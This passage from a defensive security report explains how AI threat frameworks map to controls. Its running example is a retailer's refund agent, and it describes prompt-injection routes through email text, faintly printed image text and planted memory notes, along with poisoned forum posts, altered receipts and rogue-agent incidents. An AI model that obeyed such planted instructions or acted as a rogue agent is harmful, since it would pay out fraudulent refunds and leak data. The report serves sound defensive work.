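| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review. |
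| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted content in memory or documents affects what the agent does later. |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them. |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through the work of others. |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust the agent too much and approve harmful actions or give away data. |
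| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent does harm while appearing legitimate. |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach known incidents to several of these categories. They link goal hijack to EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, and rogue agents to the "Replit meltdown", which involved an agent on a coding platform. Unusually for a security list, the rogue agents category includes misaligned behaviour that no attacker caused. The retailer's split refunds might fit in this category, or under excessive agency on the other list.

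Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests choosing which list applies by asking three questions about each AI component: whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The retailer's agent is an actor by the first and third questions because it issues refunds.

The two lists overlap. Excessive agency is on the component list but mostly concerns models that can act. Respan reports that OWASP recommends reading both lists, since many real incidents fall near the boundary between them. Reading both is sensible, but combining them into a 20-row matrix would count some controls twice. The retailer's injection filter would count under both prompt injection and agent goal hijack, and its approval limit under both excessive agency and tool misuse.

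### Categories and techniques

An OWASP category groups attacks that lead to a similar failure, whereas an ATLAS technique is a single method of attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, says that the OWASP list is practical and clear but doesn't aim to categorize attackers' tactics and techniques in detail. A category can therefore include dozens of attacks that have little in common from a defender's point of view.

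The supply chain category includes attacks that need different controls. In one, an attacker hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when someone loads the file. In another, which OWASP calls slopsquatting, a coding assistant recommends a software package with a made-up name, and an attacker has already registered a malicious package under that name. A company that accepts only digitally signed model files has a good control against some versions of the first attack and none against the second, but it can still mark the supply chain as covered on a category matrix.

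*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents the 2025 list as a control matrix. Its prompt injection row has four kinds of control: an instruction hierarchy, checks on inputs and outputs, a quarantined second model that handles untrusted text, and human review before important actions. Each addresses a different part of the problem, but a team that counts categories needs only one of them to mark the row as covered.

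OWASP's decisions about which risks to merge or leave out also affect the score. Lambros and Wilson describe 20 candidates for the 2026 list. Ten were the existing categories, four were narrower risks that the group folded into those ten, and six were new risks that it left off. A team with a control for each of the ten existing categories, and nothing for the other ten risks, would score 100% on the published list but 50% on all 20 candidates. Respan says OWASP merged risks because thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. That is reasonable for a document meant to raise awareness, since people are more likely to read ten entries than twenty, but it makes the list a coarser measure of coverage.

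The opposite error is also possible, because one attack can touch several categories. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes an attack that begins with instructions hidden in an image and ends with stolen data. Using the 2023 list, it files the attack under prompt injection, insecure output handling, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. If a team ticks all four because it can block that attack, a single defence produces 40% coverage. In a mapping of its agent-governance software to an older edition, Microsoft recommends one change to shared setup code that would close gaps in five categories. The change may well be worthwhile, but a coverage increase of up to 50 percentage points would greatly overstate the work involved.

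The retailer's own controls score much lower on the OWASP list than on its list of five threats:

| 2026 category | Retailer's control | Running? | Stopped a trial attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Injection filter, instruction to treat email as data | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Identity check | Yes | No: the check failed |
| Excessive agency | Approval limit, repeat-refund alert | Limit only | Nobody tried |
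| The other seven | None | No | No |

Claimed and deployed coverage are 30%, and tested coverage is 10%. The retailer could claim 40% by arguing that the approval limit also addresses misinformation, since a mistaken refund is a wrong output that a program acts on.

The low score is useful here because it points to risks the retailer had not thought about, such as the computing costs if someone sent it thousands of long emails. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, points out that limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because some requests cost far more than others. This kind of breadth check is probably the best use of the OWASP list in a coverage matrix.

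The poisoned answer is harder to classify. If the planted forum post only gives the address of a fraudulent website, it belongs under data and model poisoning, a category for which the retailer has no control. If the post also contains instructions to the model, it counts as prompt injection, and that row is already green. In either case, nothing screens the forum posts, because the filter checks only emails.

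### Prompt injection through text, images and memory

The same problem occurs within a single category, prompt injection. The 2026 entry includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and instructions that persist in an agent's memory. All of these reach the model through its one input, but a filter checks only the part its developers connected it to.

Suppose the retailer upgrades its agent so that it can look at customers' photos and keep notes about them. An attacker now has at least three ways to obtain an undeserved refund:

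1. *Text.* The attacker hides an instruction in the text of an email, which the filter usually catches.
2. *Image.* The attacker sends a photo of a damaged parcel with the instruction printed faintly on the label. The filter reads only the text of the email, so it never checks the instruction.
3. *Stored memory.* One message gets the agent to save a note that this customer has approval for refunds. A week later the attacker writes "Please refund my order". The second email contains nothing suspicious, and deleting the first one doesn't remove the note.

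Coverage of prompt injection is 1 out of 1 when counted by category, but the filter covers only 1 of the 3 routes. An assessment can miss this difference if all its test attacks use text. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports that a defence based on refusals cut findings in this category from 12 to zero, but the test used only six probes.

The retailer could add a filter for images and another for notes. *Agentic AI Defense* argues against relying on detection, because a detector misses any way of hiding instructions that its designers didn't anticipate. It instead proposes treating anything a tool decodes from an image as untrusted and preventing that content from triggering critical actions.

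The £50 approval limit has the same advantage. It applies to the refund rather than the message, so it works the same way for all three routes. It could still fail in the memory case if the staff who approve refunds see and believe the planted note. But on the OWASP list it fits most naturally under excessive agency, so it is missing from the prompt injection row, as it is in ATLAS.

HackerDNA also reports that the 2026 edition recommends a check devised by the programmer Simon Willison, which is whether an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three abilities can leak data to an attacker, and removing any one of them closes that path. The retailer's agent has all three. It has to read orders and emails to do its job, but the retailer could allow it to send order details only to the address already on the order. That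 would reduce the disclosure of order details whether the malicious instruction came from text, an image or memory.

The choice of list also affects whether a team notices a gap in its memory controls. In the vote that Lambros and Wilson analysed, practitioners ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth of the 20 candidates, but the published list has no separate entry for it. The agentic list does, under the name "memory and context poisoning". A team that uses both lists would therefore see that it has no control for the planted note, while a team that uses only the first list might count that risk as covered.

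### How well the OWASP list fits ATLAS

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, examined how well the two catalogues match. They coded 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 using directed content analysis, a method in which researchers start with fixed categories and look for them in the material. They found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap:

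- *OWASP categories that are underrepresented in ATLAS.* A team that wants to test its controls against past attacks will find few examples for these categories. Misinformation is a likely candidate, since ATLAS case studies involve an adversary and a wrong answer often doesn't.
- *Vulnerabilities specific to one modality* (a kind of input, such as text or images). The OWASP list is about language models, so an attack like the fraud against the Shanghai tax office's facial recognition has no obvious row.
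- *Attackers' preparations that OWASP doesn't capture.* ATLAS has separate tactics for these, while the OWASP categories describe failures in the application itself.

The retailer can set most of these preparations aside, as it would when using ATLAS. One exception is when an attacker prepares by questioning the assistant itself, as in Meiri's account. The retailer can log those conversations, and they fit in the row for hidden context exposure.

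The "substantial" alignment is weaker evidence than it sounds. Broad categories are easy to match, and researchers who start from a fixed list are more likely to see its categories in the material. MITRE also chose the case studies, so the result shows how well two catalogues fit each other but is little evidence of how well either fits the attacks organizations face.

A match between a case and a category also doesn't mean a control in that category would have stopped the attack. Stumpp's attack on MathGPT, which exposed the site's GPT-3 key, fits at least three OWASP categories: prompt injection, improper output handling and sensitive information disclosure. The prompt filter that the developers added would be enough to count prompt injection as covered. But a differently worded prompt might still get through, and the website would then run whatever code the model wrote.

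## What it means to map a control to a threat

When people fill in a cell of a coverage matrix, they say the control "maps to" the threat, which can mean anything from "both concern the same topic" to "this control stops this attack". A coverage percentage counts all of these links equally.

### Four claims behind one phrase

"Maps to" can make at least four different claims:

| Claim | Example from the retailer |
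|---|---|
| Same subject | A company policy on AI agents and the injected refund both concern how the agent behaves. |
| Partial overlap | The injection filter catches some hidden instructions in emails but never sees those in forum posts. |
| Containment | Every injected refund is a case of prompt injection. |
| Reduction | The £50 approval limit lowers the losses from injected refunds. |

A control doesn't necessarily protect against a threat just because both concern the same subject. For example, a policy could discuss prompt injection at length without making any attack harder.

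A control and a threat are different kinds of thing, but a team can compare them as sets of attacks. *S* is the set of attacks the control stops, and *T* is the set of all attacks that belong in the threat's row. The control overlaps the threat if *S* and *T* share at least one attack, and covers it completely if *S* contains all of *T*. For most ticks in a matrix, an overlap is enough.

Reduction is how much lower the risk is with the control than without it. A control can reduce the harm from prompt injection without stopping any injections, as the approval limit does.

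### NIST's relation types

NIST's guidance on recording what a mapping means, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), observes that many mappings omit how the two items are related. Its example links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's "Account Management" control. A reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent or overlap, or whether one is part of the other or has to come before it.

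They call a bare link of this kind a *concept crosswalk*, and define three styles that carry more information:

- *Set theory* mappings say that one item is a subset of, a superset of or equal to another, that the two intersect, or that they have no relationship.
- *Supportive* mappings say that one item helps to achieve another. They can also say that two items are identical, equivalent, contrary or unrelated.
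- *Structural* mappings record which items a framework places under which headings.

A set theory mapping also needs a rationale, which can be *syntactic* (comparing the wording), *semantic* (comparing the meaning) or *functional* (comparing the results of carrying the items out). For example, two NIST frameworks have nearly identical requirements on managing credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements intersect syntactically. Semantically, they are equal if both words mean the same people, but if "individuals" is broader, the requirement about "users" is a subset of the other.

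A supportive mapping can have one of three properties. *Example of* means the control is one of several ways to reach the goal. *Integral to* means the goal can't be reached without the control. *Precedes* means the control has to be in place first but isn't part of the goal.

The first three claims in the table fit these types fairly well. "Same subject" is a concept crosswalk, "partial overlap" is *intersects with*, and "containment" is *subset of* or *superset of*. Reduction has no exact match. The closest is *supports*, but that links a control to something an organization wants to achieve, and an injected refund is something the retailer wants to prevent. The retailer could rewrite the threat as a goal, such as "the agent pays only the refunds we owe", and record the approval limit as an example of a way to support it. Even then, the mapping wouldn't show how much the control helps,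 because *supports* covers helping "in whole or in part".

Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles offer no way to map the components of a technology to threats and countermeasures, and they suggest that people with unusual needs contact NIST about a custom style. Their general advice still applies to a coverage matrix. Before mapping, a team should write down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it will link and in which direction, and how exhaustive it is meant to be. The team should then record a reason for each link and have other experts review a sample.

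They also recommend recording only the strongest direct links, because a mapping full of tenuous ones loses its value. A coverage score encourages people to add weak links, since any extra link might make an empty row count as covered.

Stating the limits of a link takes little space. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links its controls for generative AI to a public set of rules for detecting attacks on agents. It calls the mapping "one-way and lossy" and explains that the rules are related to a control's intent but not equivalent to the control. Instead of a tick for the injection filter, the retailer could write a more useful entry in its matrix: "reduces injected refunds in part; reads email text only; stopped 17 of 20 trial emails".

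### SAFE-AI: from ATLAS to NIST's controls

An organization that needs auditable controls for ATLAS techniques can turn to SP 800-53, the NIST control catalogue that US federal agencies generally follow. It groups controls into 20 families with codes such as AC for access control. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report, connect the two catalogues. Their method has six steps:

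1. *Name the threat.* The report lists 40, from data poisoning to attacks on the power supply, and gives each at least one related identifier, nearly always from ATLAS.
2. *Describe the concern.* A paragraph explains why the threat matters for an AI system in particular.
3. *Divide the system into four elements.* These are the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the application, AI software and operating system), the AI model, and the AI data.
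4. *List controls for each element.* The same control can appear under several elements. The report selects 100 controls in all.
5. *State the residual risk*, meaning what remains after the organization applies the controls.
6. *Question the system's owners.* For each control, the report supplies interview questions and model answers for assessors.

For indirect prompt injection, the report lists six controls, all for the AI platform: least privilege, review of audit records, restrictions on who can make changes, malicious code protection, system monitoring, and input validation. The retailer's injection filter is input validation. Its approval limit arguably counts as least privilege, since it narrows what the agent can do alone. That would put the approval limit, the retailer's best protection against injected refunds, in the injection row, where it didn't appear in ATLAS or the OWASP list.

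The statement of residual risk is the most useful part for anyone building a matrix. For indirect injection, Kressel and colleagues warn that prompts can arrive from any uncontrolled data source, which limits how effective the controls can be. A team that copied this warning into its matrix would be less likely to assume that a green cell means the threat is solved.

The links between controls and threats are looser. The report describes controls as "particularly relevant" to a threat, or says they may help to mitigate it. This wording claims more than a shared subject but less than a reduction in risk. Each row gives one explanation for all its controls, so a reader often can't tell what each control is supposed to contribute. The explanation for model poisoning recommends access controls, continuous testing, and baselines for data and performance, but the only control listed in that row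 is a general one on supply chain processes. A team could implement that control and mark the row as covered without doing any of the three things recommended.

The four elements also don't quite fit the retailer's system. The report defines AI data as data for training and tuning, but the forum posts are data that the agent's model reads as it runs. The table lists no AI data controls for indirect injection, yet the interview questions cover how the organization scans AI data for it. An assessor using the table might therefore not ask about the forum posts, though one using the questions probably would.

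### What happens when crosswalks are chained

Teams often combine crosswalks by joining a table that links threats to categories with another that links categories to controls. This saves work, but it can create links between threats and controls that nobody has checked.

One such link follows from SAFE-AI's threat of "content manipulation", in which someone alters a document to make an AI system misread it. Suppose the retailer's agent accepts photographs of receipts, and a customer changes £18 to £180 before taking the picture. The retailer looks for a control in three steps:

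1. *Threat to category.* SAFE-AI relates content manipulation to the ATLAS technique for prompt injection.
2. *Category to control.* ATLAS links prompt injection to guardrails, and the retailer's injection filter is a guardrail.
3. *Threat to control.* The retailer concludes that its injection filter covers altered receipts.

The filter looks for hidden instructions, and the receipt contains only a false number. MITRE published links for the first two steps, and each may be reasonable for its own purpose, but nobody at MITRE judged that an injection filter stops altered receipts. A program that joins the tables on the ATLAS code would automatically link the filter to altered receipts.

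SAFE-AI relates three threats to that code: direct injection, indirect injection and content manipulation. Their rows list ten different controls in total, and only input validation appears in all three. Even input validation involves different checks, because the retailer has to look for instructions to catch an injection and compare the amount with the original order to catch an altered receipt.

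Whether a chain holds depends on the relation at each link:

| First link | Second link | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A is part of B | B is part of C | A is part of C |
| A is part of B | The control stops all of B | The control stops all of A |
| A overlaps B | The control stops all of B | The control stops some of A |
| A is part of B | The control stops some of B | Nothing certain |
| A overlaps B | B overlaps C | Nothing certain |
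| A is related to B | B is related to C | Nothing certain |

Few security controls stop every attack in a category, so chains from threats to controls usually fall in the lower half of this table. For example, a control might stop six of the ten attacks in a category. If a threat consists of three of those ten, the control might stop anywhere from none to all three. Scarfone and colleagues add that each mapping's purpose affects its meaning, so readers shouldn't assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

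In a small experiment, chained and direct mappings agreed on 7 of 11 controls. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a language model directly sort 20 controls by their role in managing risk, such as preventing losses or setting policy. The controls came from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). For 11 of them, Voicu could also reach an answer by chaining published crosswalks through a third framework, the CIS Controls.

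Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Voicu also reports Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here observed agreement was 64% and kappa was 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 32%. The test can't show which route was wrong in the four disputed cases, and 11 controls is a small sample. But a team that used only the chained route would not have found these disagreements.

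Voicu also tested whether the model could distinguish controls that assess a threat from controls that resist one, using eight pairs of similarly worded descriptions. The model got three pairs right, although it had agreed closely with a human expert on the main task (a kappa of 0.85). The high overall agreement did not reveal this weakness. The distinction matters most for a coverage matrix because a control that only assesses a threat doesn't reduce it until somebody acts on the results.

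### NIST's unfinished overlays

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI partly because NIST had not adapted SP 800-53 to AI. NIST has since begun adapting it through *overlays*, which are sets of its controls tailored to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST's project page, proposes five overlays, one each for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST renamed the project on October 20, 2026, following the executive order on the term "super intelligence".

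Progress has been slow. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025. The newest document on its page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is still an outline of the predictive overlay that NIST circulated for a workshop in January. The outline covers systems that produce outputs such as forecasts and classifications, so it is of little help to the retailer, which needs the overlay for single agents.

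NIST also plans to link SP 800-53 to its guidance on secure AI development and on preventing misuse of powerful models. In January 2026, the page on use cases from NIST (2025) still listed that mapping as "resources pending". For now, a team applying SP 800-53 to an agent must use an unofficial mapping such as SAFE-AI or make its own.

### CoSAI's review and the OWASP crosswalk

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from companies including Google, Cisco and IBM, reviewed the main frameworks from a defender's point of view. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) finds a different gap in each:

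- NIST's AI risk framework helps organizations identify risks but gives too little detail on how to address them.
- ATLAS describes attacks well but lacks detailed countermeasures.
- The OWASP list is practical but covers only language models and fits poorly with company-wide risk management.
- The zero trust model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explicitly leaves out recommendations on integrating AI.
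- Amazon's scoping matrix helps to divide responsibilities between a company and its suppliers but gives few technical details.
- MIT's AI Risk Repository catalogues more than 1,000 risks with little on how to mitigate them.

CoSAI considers the mismatch in abstraction the hardest problem. A company finds "establish AI governance" in one framework and a specific change to a model's training in another, and its security team has to improvise everything in between. CoSAI concludes that organizations need "translation layers that don't yet exist". This was a little too strong, because SAFE-AI, published three months earlier, translates into SP 800-53. But it covers only that standard, and many companies also have to meet others.

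OWASP released a much broader translation, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, on September 1, 2026. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, and OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a given risk and to assess gaps in coverage. Checking the whole crosswalk would take a lot of work, because there are 1,275 pairs of a vulnerability and a framework, and each pair may involve several controls.

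The links can't all mean the same thing, because the frameworks are of different kinds. A link from an OWASP risk to an article of the EU AI Act, which is a law, may identify a legal duty, but a link to a technique in ATLAS, which is mainly a catalogue of attacks, may only identify another description of the same attack, which isn't a control.

An earlier version shows how such a crosswalk can produce a score. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by the project's leader, Guilherme Junior, describes 41 vulnerabilities from three lists, 20 frameworks, and a web tool advertised to "score your coverage in 60 seconds". Users select the frameworks they implement, and the tool displays their gaps. But a company can adopt a framework without running every control in it, so the score measures claimed coverage at best. Users can also upload results from testing tools, which makes the score more informative.

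The same document has a "framework coverage matrix" of the 20 frameworks against the three lists, and all 60 cells have a tick. A tick means that somebody has written a mapping for that combination, not that the framework deals adequately with the risks on the list. Both versions are probably most useful as an index. If the retailer's bank asks how its card-payment standard applies to prompt injection, the retailer can use the crosswalk to find which requirements to read.

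### What a score of 74.4% measures

Some mappings also grade each link. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* rates how well SP 800-53 addresses each of the 243 clauses in CSA's matrix, giving each clause a percentage, a rationale and a note on what is missing. The average is 74.4%, with 37 clauses rated full (85 to 100%), 161 substantial (65 to 84%), 43 partial (40 to 64%) and 2 weak (1 to 39%).

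This comparison is between two lists of controls, so the 74.4% measures how fully one catalogue's text meets the other's requirements, in the scorer's opinion. It doesn't measure the share of threats that SP 800-53 addresses, or anything about a running system. It could still help a federal contractor estimate how much extra work CSA's matrix would involve, though the notes on gaps are more useful for that than the average.

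Open Security Architecture attributes the percentages to "expert coverage weightings", but its introduction to the analysis doesn't include the experts' names, how many there were or how often they agreed. According to Voicu, there is also no authoritative crosswalk between CSA's matrix and NIST to check the scores against.

Some of the reasoning doesn't match its clause. For example, the clause on AI sandboxing has a rationale about penetration testing and a gap about red teaming. The clause on protecting AI caches has a gap about where models come from, and the one on source code management discusses monitoring. The rationale for input validation cites controls on network boundaries and information flow but not the SP 800-53 control called "Information Input Validation". The scorers may have written some of these entries for a different version of the list, but whatever the reason, the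 scores for these clauses deserve little trust.

The choice of summary also matters. The same 243 judgements can produce very different headlines:

| What counts as covered | Clauses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any coverage at all | 243 | 100% |
| Substantial or full | 198 | 81% |
| Full only | 37 | 15% |
| Average of the percentages | All | 74.4% |

The decimal place suggests more precision than the method can support. If a second group of experts put every clause in the same band as the first but chose different percentages within the bands, their average could be anywhere from 63% to 83%.

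The average also depends on how CSA divided its matrix into clauses. Encryption and key management have 21, including separate clauses for activating, suspending and deactivating keys, while AI sandboxing has one. If the average gives each clause equal weight, as it appears to, encryption and key management count 21 times as much as sandboxing. An older catalogue such as SP 800-53 is also likely to do well on conventional controls like these. The 74.4% describes an older edition of the matrix. CSA has since moved to version 1.1 and published its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) in June.

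### Splitting and merging threats

How the threats are divided into rows affects a threat matrix in the same way. Suppose a company uses the ten OWASP categories and has a control for six of them. One of the six is supply chain, where its only control is to reject model files that lack a valid digital signature. It has no control for data and model poisoning.

SAFE-AI divides the supply chain into four threats, which concern models, data, AI tools, and components of the environment. The company could adopt that division, or it could merge the supply chain with poisoning on the grounds that both involve tampering. Its controls stay the same throughout:

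| How the company counts | Covered | Rows | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten OWASP categories | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Supply chain split in four, control counted for models only | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| Supply chain split in four, each part inheriting the tick | 9 | 13 | 69% |
| Supply chain merged with poisoning | 6 | 9 | 67% |

Suppose *k* of *n* rows have a control, and the team splits one of those *k* rows into *m* parts, of which *j* have a control. Coverage changes from *k* ÷ *n* to (*k* − 1 + *j*) ÷ (*n* − 1 + *m*), so it rises only if (*j* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1) is greater than the old coverage. In the second line of the table, *j* is 1 and *m* is 4, so this ratio is 0 and coverage falls. In the third line, *j* is 4, so the ratio is 1 and coverage rises.

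A team can remove much of this effect by fixing the weight of each category before splitting it. If the supply chain keeps its tenth of the total, each of its four parts counts for a fortieth. If the control is counted only for models, coverage is 5/10 + 1/40, or 52.5%. The drop from 60% now reflects the team's discovery that its control protects only one part of the supply chain. If all four parts had a control, the score would stay at 60%. Equal weights are still arbitrary, and a company with good loss estimates could use those estimates as weights instead.

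Smaller rows make it easier to say exactly what a control does, but they take longer to map. Scarfone and colleagues note that mapping a product's features to the 20 families in SP 800-53 is quicker than mapping them to individual controls, but generally less valuable. They also warn that going through 1,000 low-level items may take more time than is practical and produce detail nobody needs. For a coverage matrix, it is sensible to stop splitting rows once the same controls apply to every attack in a row. The supply chain row is still too broad by that standard, because a signature check on model files does not protect against a poisoned dataset.

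## Layered reference architectures

The columns of a coverage matrix affect its results as much as the rows do. The retailer defined its own five columns, but it could have started from a *reference architecture*, a standard diagram that divides one kind of system into layers. Several organizations publish reference architectures for AI systems, but these organizations disagree about the number of layers and what belongs in each.

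### What counts as a layer

A *layer* is a part of a system at which a control can act. Something passes into it and something comes out, so a control placed there can check, change or block what passes. The retailer's tools are a layer because software can check the amount of a refund before paying it. Layers are easy to confuse with three other ways of dividing a system:

- A *life-cycle stage* is a period in a system's life, such as training or deployment. The retailer could screen forum posts when it loads them into the retrieval store or later, when the agent looks them up. Those are different stages at the same layer. CoSAI (2025) records life-cycle stage in a field of its own.
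- A *trust boundary* is a line between parties that do not trust each other. It can run through the middle of a layer. The retrieval store holds policy pages written by staff next to forum posts written by anyone.
- An *owner* is the party that answers for a component. The supplier answers for the retailer's model and the retailer answers for the system prompt, though both sit in the model layer. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which has a five-layer model of its own, calls for exactly one accountable party per component, so it would list the model and the prompt separately.

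An agent can cross many trust boundaries in one job. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts in a programmer's editor, calls an outside tool server and finally writes to another company's application. The controls that applied in the editor no longer apply by that last step.

### Why a threat list can't show where a control sits

"Prompt injection: filter" is a true entry for the retailer's system, but it doesn't show that the filter reads only emails. An attack takes a path through the system, and a control can act on it only if the path goes through the control's layer. Two of the retailer's threats take these paths:

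- *Injected refund*: email intake → model → tools.
- *Poisoned answer*: retrieval store → model → reply to the customer.

The filter is on the first path and not the second, though a threat list can place both attacks in the same row.

Some control catalogues show where controls belong in a system. FINOS maps its controls onto a diagram of a multi-agent system, with its "AI firewall" in the guardrail components and its encryption control on the store of retrievable documents. A diagram still needs a threat list, because a box labelled "tools" doesn't show what could go wrong there. *Overview*, a guide to the MAESTRO method, therefore presents layer-by-layer analysis as a complement to OWASP's list of agent threats.

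### MAESTRO

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance. It has seven layers and lists 50 threats across them:

| Layer | Examples of threats | In the retailer's system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Inputs crafted to fool the model, hidden triggers, theft of the model | The rented model |
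| 2. Data operations | Poisoned or altered data, compromised retrieval | Retrieval store, order database |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious code in libraries, attacks on input handling | The software that runs the agent's loop |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Compromised containers, denial of service | Rented cloud servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Evasion of detection, data leaks through logs | Logs and alerts |
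| 6. Security and compliance | Evasion or takeover of AI security tools | Injection filter, if it is an AI model |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Impersonation, tool misuse, manipulated goals | Customers' emails, refund and lookup tools |

A team using MAESTRO works through six steps. It divides its system among the layers, identifies the relevant threats at each, looks for threats that cross layers, and rates every threat by likelihood and impact. It then plans mitigations and, in the last step, puts them in place and keeps monitoring. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied the seven layers to a prototype agent that monitors computer networks.

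MAESTRO is much stronger on threats than on controls. Huang advises tailoring controls to the threats at each layer but doesn't list controls for each layer. The specific suggestions, such as red teaming and monitoring for unsafe behaviour, apply to the system as a whole. Huang also doesn't specify who operates each layer. In the retailer's case, the supplier runs layer 1, a cloud company runs most of layer 4, and the retailer runs the rest.

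The injected email is hard to place, and two careful teams could put it in different cells. Huang's article doesn't list prompt injection under any layer. It mentions it only later, as the threat to a loosely constrained conversational agent, with input validation and safety filters as the mitigations. The closest entries in the layers are attacks on input handling at layer 3, and goal manipulation and tool misuse at layer 7. The email arguably also fits layer 1, since the attack works by manipulating the model.

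Layer 6 doesn't fit the definition of a layer very well. Huang describes it as a vertical layer that cuts across all the others, so an attack doesn't pass through it to reach another layer. The threats listed for it cover less than its name suggests, because they all concern AI tools that do security work.

A second version is on its way. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers, and it also has cross-cutting layers, for governance, safety, monitoring and identity. It follows the drawing in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which groups the ten layers into three domains:

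- Infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3).
- Agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7).
- Governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10).

### SAIF and the CoSAI risk map

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a map of how organizations build and use AI models, which *SAIF risk map components* divides into four areas. The data area covers where training data comes from and how developers clean it. The infrastructure area covers code, training, storage and serving (making a finished model available to applications). The model area covers the model itself and the handling of inputs and outputs, and the application area covers products and agents.

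Google's *Risks* lists 15 risks, the controls for each, and who can apply them. "Creators" train or develop models, and "consumers" build products with them. One risk from each area shows how this works:

| Area | Risk | Controls include | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning | Cleaning training data, restricting access to it | Creators |
| Infrastructure | Theft of the model | Access control, inventories | Both |
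| Model | Prompt injection | Checks on inputs and outputs, adversarial training | Both |
| Application | Rogue actions | Limits on permissions, user approval | Consumers |

Google assigns four of the 15 risks to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. The retailer is a consumer, so it can act on 11 of the risks and depends entirely on its supplier for the other four. MAESTRO has no equivalent of this column.

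In Google's list of risks, the injected email is a prompt injection and the refund it triggers is a rogue action. The case may also involve a third risk, "insecure integrated component", because the refund function pays any amount the model enters. Google deliberately separates these risks and notes that an injection does more damage when the other two are present.

This separation suits the retailer. Its approval limit was missing from the prompt injection row in both ATLAS and the OWASP list, but here it counts as a control against rogue actions because it is a form of user approval. Google's definition of a rogue action also includes accidents, so the map covers the mistaken refund and the split refunds.

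Google donated the SAIF data to CoSAI in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI now maintains the data as its Risk Map. The lower half of the map shows how developers create a model, and the upper half shows how others build applications with it. A company that rents a model from another developer will mostly need the upper half.

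In October 2025, CoSAI replaced the single component for agents and plugins in its map with separate components for reasoning, tools, memory and retrieved content. The map also links every control to the risks it addresses, the components where it applies and the parties who should run it. These links provide most of what a coverage matrix needs, although each one is a judgement by the map's contributors.

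### Google's design for agents

Google's *Focus on Agents* enlarges one part of the SAIF map. It follows a request through four parts of an agent:

1. *Application and perception* collects the user's instructions, together with background material such as open documents. It has to separate trusted commands from untrusted text, and the threat is that it fails to.
2. The *reasoning core* is one or more models that plan what to do, often in a loop. Planted text can change the plan.
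3. *Orchestration* connects the plan to tools, memory and retrieved content. Threats here include lasting malicious memories, poisoned content and tools with deceptive descriptions.
4. *Response rendering* formats the agent's output for display in the user's application. If nothing cleans the output first, it can leak data or run as code in a web browser.

Google lists three controls for agents: user approval, limits on permissions, and logs of what the agent does and why. Consumers can implement all three. Google maps the controls to risks such as rogue actions, not to the four parts, so the retailer has to decide which part each control belongs in. If the refund tool enforces the £50 limit, that limit belongs in orchestration.

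In this design, the injected email enters at perception, changes the plan in the reasoning core and causes a tool in orchestration to send the money. The theft doesn't involve response rendering. How perception should handle the email depends on whether it is a direct or an indirect injection. Perception should pass on a user's query but treat instructions in background material as untrusted, so the retailer has to decide who the user is before it can use the diagram to work out what perception should block.

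### Where the Agent Control Standard lets controls act

A drawing can show that a control belongs just before the refund tool, but the retailer can only put one there if its agent software allows it. OWASP's Agent Control Standard addresses this. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as defining how agent platforms expose *hooks*, points in an agent's operation at which outside software can step in. Its developers released version 0.1.0 in May 2026, and OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that they had donated it. (Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials.)

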